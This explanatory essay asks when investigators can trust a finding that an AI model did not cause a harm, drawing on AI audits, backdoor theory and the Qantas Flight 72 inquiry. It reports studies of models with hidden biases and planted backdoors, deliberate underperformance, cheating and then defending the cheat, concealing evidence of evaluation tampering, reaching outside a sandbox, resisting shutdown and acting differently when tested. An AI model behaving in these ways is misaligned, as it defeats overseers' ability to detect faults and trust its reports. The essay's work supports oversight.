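If investigators initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a model had a hidden behaviour, a search with a 22.2 per cent chance of detecting it would lower that estimate only to 8 per cent if it found nothing. Even if they used the best tool and found nothing, the estimate would still be 4.5 per cent.

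Access to the model's internals was of limited help, and the best tool did not need it. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model then continued. Tools that read internal activity improved results on the easiest models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but made them slightly worse on the hardest. One such tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label. With it, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, up from one, because the tool revealed features related to government and regulation. In other cases, the agent had the right clue but failed to interpret it.

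A search can miss a simple behaviour if the questions never trigger it. One model had a planted bias that made it give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, while it behaved normally with everyone else. The agent searching for the bias rarely found it through ordinary questioning, because the agent had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked there, and the agent found the bias in 15 of 16 runs for one version.

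Rates in a real investigation could be higher or lower than these. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a planted behaviour may leave clearer traces than one that emerges gradually in training, but a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better. The agent also always made ten guesses and succeeded if one was right. Investigators without an answer key would have to work out which guess was right, or whether all ten were wrong. The benchmark therefore does not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

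The UK government's AI Security Institute did include harmless models in a similar contest, described in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team tried to identify those. Reading the models' outputs and asking them whether they were underperforming on purpose largely failed. Detectors trained on the models' internal activity worked at first, until the first team added harmless oddities that set them off. Training a model on a single correct example restored its full performance every time, but it improved the harmless models too, so the improvement didn't show whether a model had been underperforming deliberately. Outside investigators can often only read a model's outputs and question it, so finding no problem may be very weak evidence that there was none.

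### Faults that nobody can feasibly find

A sufficiently skilled adversary could defeat even full access. A backdoor is a planted fault that makes a model misbehave on inputs containing a secret signal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved two results about such faults:

- For any model, someone who controls the training can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect by testing the model's responses.
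- For certain simple training methods, the backdoor can stay undetectable even if investigators have the weights and the training data.

Both results rest on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. No one has shown that the second result covers the way companies train large language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted by contaminating training data do not have this kind of cryptographic protection.

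The theorem applies to sabotage, not accidents. An ordinary training flaw may be hard to find, but nothing guarantees this, because nobody designed it to be hidden. For most incidents, the result rules out only the strongest claim, that inspection has shown that *no* fault exists. It matters more if investigators have reason to distrust whoever trained the model.

### What researchers can read inside a model

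Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Researchers once hoped it would lead to a complete explanation, so that investigators could check a model somewhat as engineers check code. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from that goal towards safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Translating internal activity into readable text is going better, and Anthropic uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) described a similar change of direction by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

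Investigators need these tools more as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. An investigator who finds nothing suspicious in such a model's reasoning therefore learns less than they would have from reading a model's reasoning a year ago.

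For now, internal evidence is more useful for suggesting a cause than for excluding one. Investigators can test a suspicious feature in a replay, but if they find no such feature, their tool may have missed it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that internal evidence alone is unlikely to convince many people that a model is dangerous. A developer would have the same difficulty using it to convince people that a model did not cause a harm, since outsiders usually cannot repeat the analysis without the weights.

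Mathematical proof can rule out some faults in a neural network, but so far mainly for small networks and narrow properties. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified parts of an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They proved, for instance, that a network's score for a certain piece of advice stayed within a limit for every position and speed in a given range. Each network had 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights, while the model in AuditBench has about five million times as many weights. Other researchers have verified larger image-recognition networks, typically proving that slight changes to a particular picture cannot change the network's answer.

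A similar proof for a chatbot would be difficult both because of the model's size and because engineers would first have to define a harmful answer mathematically. They can more easily prove things about the ordinary code around a model. For example, if they prove that a permission check blocks every command to delete live data, the agent cannot delete the shop's records, whatever its weights contain.

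### Models that suspect a test

Replays and audits are informative only if the model behaves as it would in normal use. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

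Suppose a model does harm in 1 per cent of real cases but never when it identifies a run as a test, and it identifies 96 per cent of test runs. The harm can then appear in only 40 of 1,000 test runs, and there is a 67 per cent chance that all 40 will be clean. Investigators should therefore apply the rule of three to 40 runs instead of 1,000, which raises the upper limit on the harm rate from 0.3 to 7.5 per cent.

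This is a worst case, because a model can mention a test without changing what it does. Kimi K2.5 warned the investors about equally often whether or not its reasoning mentioned a test. Suspecting a test can even make a model behave worse. In the shutdown experiment, Gemini did not comply in some runs even though it was warned in advance. In 89 per cent of those runs, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge.

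The same doubt applies to reassuring trends. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its test environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. It also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Better training could explain most of the improvement, but investigators can't tell from these figures how much of it would persist outside a test.

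A model is less likely to recognise a replay of a real incident as a test, because the inputs come from real use. When AISI ran real tasks through its testing software, models could not reliably distinguish them from the original records. The safety scenarios that the software generated were still somewhat recognisable. AISI found no research sabotage by three Claude models in those scenarios, but these were the tests the models had the best chance of recognising. An investigator who simulates missing tool results in a replay may introduce similar clues that it is a test.

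### Is a model's own explanation evidence?

The simplest way to investigate a model is to ask it why it acted. Its answer is more text from the same system and can depend on how investigators phrase the question. After Kimi K2 Thinking had cheated in the secret-number game, researchers asked it whether its solution was legitimate, and it said yes in 16 of 20 cases. When they presented the same kind of record as somebody else's work, it never called the solution legitimate. In a mock security audit where the logs were supposedly missing, it claimed in four of 20 cases to have found the number by an honest search.

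A model's explanation can seem sincere and still rank the causes wrongly. In the investor experiment, Kimi K2.5 cited investor protection in all of its justifications for its warnings, legal compliance in 97 per cent and ethics in 84 per cent. Yet removing the ethical content reduced the warnings about three times as much as any other single change. When the researchers made the model rank its motives, it put human rights first, which matched the experiment, but they needed the experiment to tell which of the two accounts was right.

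A model's denial is weak evidence if training has discouraged it from confessing, as in AuditBench. Confessions are also unreliable. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered their models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often admitted to problems they did not have, and the investigating agent did worse than when it used conversation alone.

Self-reports do contain some information. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) describes models that became harmful after narrow training and were repaired by further training. The models described themselves as more harmful after the narrow training and less harmful after the repair, in line with their behaviour. This supports asking a model about its general tendencies, but a model that describes those accurately may still give the wrong reason for one deletion.

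Investigators can test a model's explanation of its behaviour by altering its reasoning. DeepSeek R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted to tampering with an evaluation. When asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, it concealed the note in 46.9 per cent of runs, and its reasoning often mentioned that it was the same model as the writer. The researchers regenerated the reasoning while removing every such sentence, and concealment fell to 33.0 per cent. When they instead attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing employee, it fell to 7.4 per cent. Being the same model as the writer therefore influenced concealment, but the first test alone would have suggested a much smaller effect.

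## What would make a "model not at fault" finding trustworthy?

Replays, audits and code searches can all miss a fault, so readers of a negative finding have to judge how the investigators reached it. Air accident investigators have long written such findings, and one Australian case shows how they word them and protect them from pressure.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. The movement threw people without seat belts against the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 on board. After three years of work, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) attributed the accident to two problems that coincided:

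1. The aircraft had three units that measured its speed, altitude and angle to the oncoming air. One of them began to send brief false values, or spikes, probably because it attached the label of one measurement to the value of another.
2. The flight control computers should have ignored the false angles. When one unit's angle differed sharply from the others, the software used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. It could not handle a second spike that came 1.2 seconds after the first, and it commanded the nose down.

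The investigators never found out what triggered the spikes. They considered six possible triggers: a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, physical conditions such as heat or vibration, electromagnetic interference, and a high-energy particle striking a chip. They concluded that the first five had "probably not" triggered the failure. They said they had too little evidence to decide about the particle, partly because they had no practicable way to test the units at a suitable facility.

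The bureau blamed the software in one computer and probably cleared the software in another, so a headline that said "software not at fault" would have been wrong.

The investigators used evidence from the whole fleet to argue against a software bug. The failure had occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation, twice in the same unit. More than 8,000 units were in service, most with the same software. If all had been equally prone to the failure, the chance of two of the three failures occurring in the same unit was about 1 in 2,700. That unit had also received a new software version between its two failures. These facts suggest a weakness in its hardware, though they cannot exclude a bug that appears only on weak hardware.

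The investigators also tested a popular theory that interference from a powerful naval radio station had caused the three failures, which had all happened within 1,000 kilometres of it. They calculated that the unit was required to withstand 25,000 times the interference that the station could have caused on the Qantas flight. They then tested the failed unit at the station's frequency and flew the aircraft over the station while it was transmitting. Neither test produced a fault.

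The finding on the five triggers is ambiguous because, on the bureau's scale, each could be "unlikely" even if one of them was probably responsible. The analysis reduces this doubt by calling each trigger unlikely or very unlikely and giving reasons, but a single probability that any of the five was responsible would have been clearer. News coverage preserved the bureau's qualifications better than it did NASA's. FlightGlobal quoted the words "probably not triggered" and reported that the origins remained unknown.

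### Separating safety from blame

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau does not assign blame and is independent of regulators, policy makers and airlines. It cannot enforce its recommendations, but recipients must respond within 90 days. Australian law keeps its final reports out of civil and criminal trials, and US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's reports from lawsuits for damages.

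This separation makes it safer for people to talk. An engineer can help prevent the next accident by admitting that they skipped a test, and the published report will not become evidence against the company. The disadvantage is that injured people have to prove their case separately.

Even investigators with no stake in who is blamed may need the manufacturer's knowledge. The Australian team needed expertise from Airbus and Northrop Grumman, which made the failed unit. The team sent a draft to both companies, the airline and crew, and regulators and investigators in other countries, so that people with opposing interests could look for mistakes.

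AI developers usually investigate their own products. They have a reason to stop looking once they find a user's mistake, and their lawyers have a reason to keep the details private.

### Nine conditions

Some of these conditions are established practice or published proposals, and others are inferences from the Toyota dispute and similar failures. Nobody has tested them as a set.

1. *The claim is narrow.* Investigators name the version of the model, the harm and the part of the system they are clearing. Otherwise officials can turn "we found no fault" into "there is no fault", as they did with NASA's study. The Qantas report follows this practice.
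2. *Investigators list the rival causes in advance*, with a starting probability for each and a share for causes nobody has thought of. This prevents them from stopping at the first explanation that fits. Accident investigators routinely list candidates. Fixing the list before seeing the evidence is an inference, borrowed from medical trials, whose researchers register in advance what they will measure.
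3. *They state a detection probability and how they tested it.* Without it, readers cannot distinguish a thorough search from a five-minute one. Engineers already plant faults to test software reviews, but neither NASA nor the Australian bureau reported such a figure. Requiring one is an inference.
4. *Someone other than the developer checks the premises.* NASA relied on Toyota's statement that the Camry's memory corrected errors, which was wrong. This condition is an inference from that mistake.
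5. *The developer preserves the evidence before any patch.* Otherwise a replay may clear a faulty model by testing its repaired successor. European law already contains a limited version of this rule.
6. *Positive evidence supports another cause.* This prevents investigators from blaming whichever suspect is left. Fire investigators have adopted the rule. The Qantas team had no positive evidence for any trigger, so it left the trigger undetermined.
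7. *A second team gets the same access.* Barr's team read code that NASA's engineers never saw. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request.
8. *The investigators publish dissent.* Otherwise a divided team can look unanimous. International aviation rules let a participating state have its comments appended to the final report. In the Qantas case, French investigators wanted the bureau to treat a gap in the supplier's failure analysis as a continuing safety issue. The bureau printed the objection and replied that it lacked evidence of a problem with the supplier's process.
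9. *They say what would reopen the case.* NHTSA went on relying on NASA's study after Barr had disputed its premises, apparently without reading his report. Aviation rules require a state to reopen an investigation if significant new evidence appears.

The third and fourth conditions matter most when investigators have no trustworthy record of another cause and must rely on a search.

### What the law required by late 2026

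The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Article 73 requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to a national authority. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025), which quotes this definition, says many of its terms are vague.

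*Article 73* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. They have 10 days if someone dies, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or involves a widespread breach of the law. They may send an incomplete report first.

The developer must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before the investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later work on the causes. This rule is weaker than the fifth condition because it requires notice, not a preserved copy. It also mentions only alterations made during an investigation, so a developer might argue that it does not cover a routine update.

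A bigger weakness is that the developer makes the first judgement about causation. It must report once it has established a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If it decides on the first day that a user was to blame, it may conclude that it has nothing to report, and no authority will hear of the case. For deaths, the developer must report even a suspected link. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision.

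Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably binds few developers yet because an amending law of July 2026 postponed the chapter that defines high-risk systems. That chapter will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those used by public authorities must comply by a later deadline. The law also delays the duty to build in automatic logs and keep them for at least six months, which postpones the requirement for records that investigators need.

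The guidance was also late. The Act set a deadline of August 2025, but the European Commission's (2025) consultation on a draft ran until November. Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), distinguishes initial, follow-up and final reports, which at least allows a developer to revise its conclusion about the cause.

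The amending law gives new powers to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. They cover most systems where one company makes both the product and the general-purpose model inside it. The office can order access to a system, require the company to keep data, and appoint outside experts. If it closes a case because a company promised to comply, it can reopen the case if it learns that the company supplied misleading information. These powers could support several of the nine conditions, but they exist to check compliance with the Act and do not require anyone to establish what caused a harm.

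Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to document and report serious incidents. The Commission's form for these reports dates from 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, 2025). According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* (2025), the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is partly similar to aviation's approach, but the reports still go to authorities that can impose penalties.

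California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and is planned to take effect in January 2027. It requires reports within 72 hours. Both laws focus on catastrophic risks, so neither would normally apply to one patient's overdose.

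No independent body appears to investigate AI incidents in general, although in 2017 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. The same year, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box" to record their inputs and decisions. Vehicles are the main exception. The NTSB already investigates some crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who would investigate self-driving vehicles without assigning blame.

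### Objections

Developers worry that investigators will expose their trade secrets. Barr's work in the Toyota litigation shows that outsiders can read confidential code without publishing it, but also that the public may then be unable to check their conclusions. Investigators could keep the code and weights secret but publish their claims, their tests and the number of planted faults they found.

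The second team does not need its own copy of the model's weights, which would give thieves a second target. It can choose the inputs and the planted faults while the developer runs the model on its own servers. The team then has to trust that the developer is running the right version. To help with this, the developer could give an outside body a hash of every release, a short code that is calculated from the model's file and changes if anyone alters a single weight. The team could later use the hash to confirm that the preserved model is the one the developer released. It would still need server records to show that this version was running when the harm occurred.

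Logs raise a privacy problem because they contain what people told the model. A hospital could keep its logs encrypted, open only those relevant to an incident and run the replays on its own premises. Privacy also favours deleting logs early, but some harms take years to appear. If a model overlooks a tumour and the hospital keeps logs for only six months, the relevant ones may be gone by the time anyone notices. Someone has to decide how long to keep logs, and the answer should probably differ between a hospital and a homework app.

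Cost is a good reason not to investigate every wrong answer as thoroughly as Qantas 72. But no one has to conclude that the model was not at fault. Investigators can honestly report "undetermined" at little expense, and a developer that wants to say more can pay for the evidence. Investigators can also match their effort to the harm, though they will then miss some early warnings. The unit that failed on Qantas 72 had first failed in 2006, when it caused little more than false alarms. Nobody investigated further, and the Australian bureau considered that decision reasonable even in hindsight.

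Preserving evidence need not keep a dangerous system in use, because the developer can switch the system off, copy it and then repair it. Airbus gave pilots a new procedure eight days after the Qantas accident, long before anyone had finished examining the failed unit. When another unit failed in December 2008, the crew followed an updated version of the procedure and shut off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

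### An invented case: the wrong dose

A two-year-old girl arrives at a hospital where an AI assistant calculates doses and drafts prescriptions, which a doctor approves. She weighs 12 kilograms and needs 10 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, or 120 milligrams. She receives 210 milligrams and becomes seriously ill. Her record gives her weight as 21 kilograms. The hospital blames the assistant, and the developer replies that the admissions clerk mistyped the weight.

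In the EU, software that calculates doses would normally count as a medical device. Article 73 requires reports about such devices only for breaches of fundamental rights, so the hospital's case would fall mainly under the medical device rules. Those rules have their own reporting deadlines and a similar restriction on altering the product.

The developer's explanation fits the dose exactly, because 21 times 10 is 210. But other explanations may fit too. Before opening any logs, the investigators write down their list:

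- The clerk typed 21.
- The assistant wrote 21 into the record.
- The record system saved another patient's weight.
- The assistant used the right weight but drafted the wrong dose.
- The doctor changed the draft, or the nurse gave a different amount.
- Something else happened.

The developer says the second explanation is impossible because the assistant can only read the weight field. A hospital engineer tests this and finds that the assistant can also write to it, since it copies weights from scanned admission forms. The number in the record therefore does not show who entered it.

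To settle the matter, the investigators need evidence from several places:

1. The paper form and the reading from the scales, which establish the true weight.
2. The record system's log of which account entered 21, and when. The assistant must not be able to alter this log.
3. The exact text that the assistant received and produced that day, with a preserved copy of the model, its instructions and the software that ran it.
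4. Replays with a weight of 21 and with a weight of 12.
5. The prescription as the doctor saw it, including any warning, and the nurse's record of the amount given.
6. The assistant's specification, and a pharmacist's opinion on whether a weight of 21 kilograms for a two-year-old should have raised a question.

What they can honestly write depends on how much of this survives.

| State of the evidence | Strongest sentence it permits |
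|---|---|
| Only the recorded weight and the dose are available | "The dose is consistent with a wrong weight of 21 kilograms, but we cannot determine who or what entered it." |
| The developer updated the assistant before anyone copied it, and the new version passes every test | "The current version did not make this error in our tests. We cannot tell whether the earlier version did." |
| The entry log is missing, and a search that found 34 of 40 planted faults found no real one | "We found no fault in the assistant that could have caused this overdose. Our search found 85 per cent of planted faults." |
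| The entry log is missing, but clerks swap digits ten times as often as the assistant does | "The clerk probably entered the wrong weight." |
| The log shows that the clerk typed 21, but the assistant's input and output are lost | "The clerk entered the wrong weight. We cannot determine whether the assistant also contributed." |
| The clerk typed 21, the replays give the standard dose for each weight, and the doctor dismissed a clear warning | "The clerk's error contributed to the overdose. A fault in the assistant very probably did not." |
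| The same, but the assistant gave no warning, and a warning would probably have stopped the dose | "The clerk's error and the missing warning both contributed." |
| The log shows that the clerk typed 12 and the assistant changed it to 21 | "The assistant entered the wrong weight. The developer's explanation is incorrect." |

The fourth row requires more testing than it may seem. Suppose that clerks and the assistant each enter half of the hospital's weights, and an audit shows that clerks swap digits once in 2,000 entries. If the assistant does so once in 20,000, there is a 91 per cent probability that the clerk is responsible, leaving other causes aside. But by the rule of three, a thousand error-free forms would show only that the assistant's rate is below about 1 in 330, so it could still be much higher than the clerks'. The investigators would need 60,000 error-free forms to show that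 it is below 1 in 20,000.

Investigators also need separate evidence on whether the missing warning contributed to the overdose. It probably did if the hospital's doctors correct the dose after 80 per cent of such warnings, and probably did not if they dismiss 80 per cent of them. Even in the second case, the assistant still has a fault that could harm another child. A typical two-year-old weighs about 12 kilograms, so the developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the need for a check.

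A second team then repeats the replays with inputs it chooses. If the developer maintains that checking weights was the hospital's job, the investigators print that objection beside their answer. They also state that they would reopen the case if another patient received a dose based on swapped digits, or if someone discovered that the assistant could have altered the log after all.
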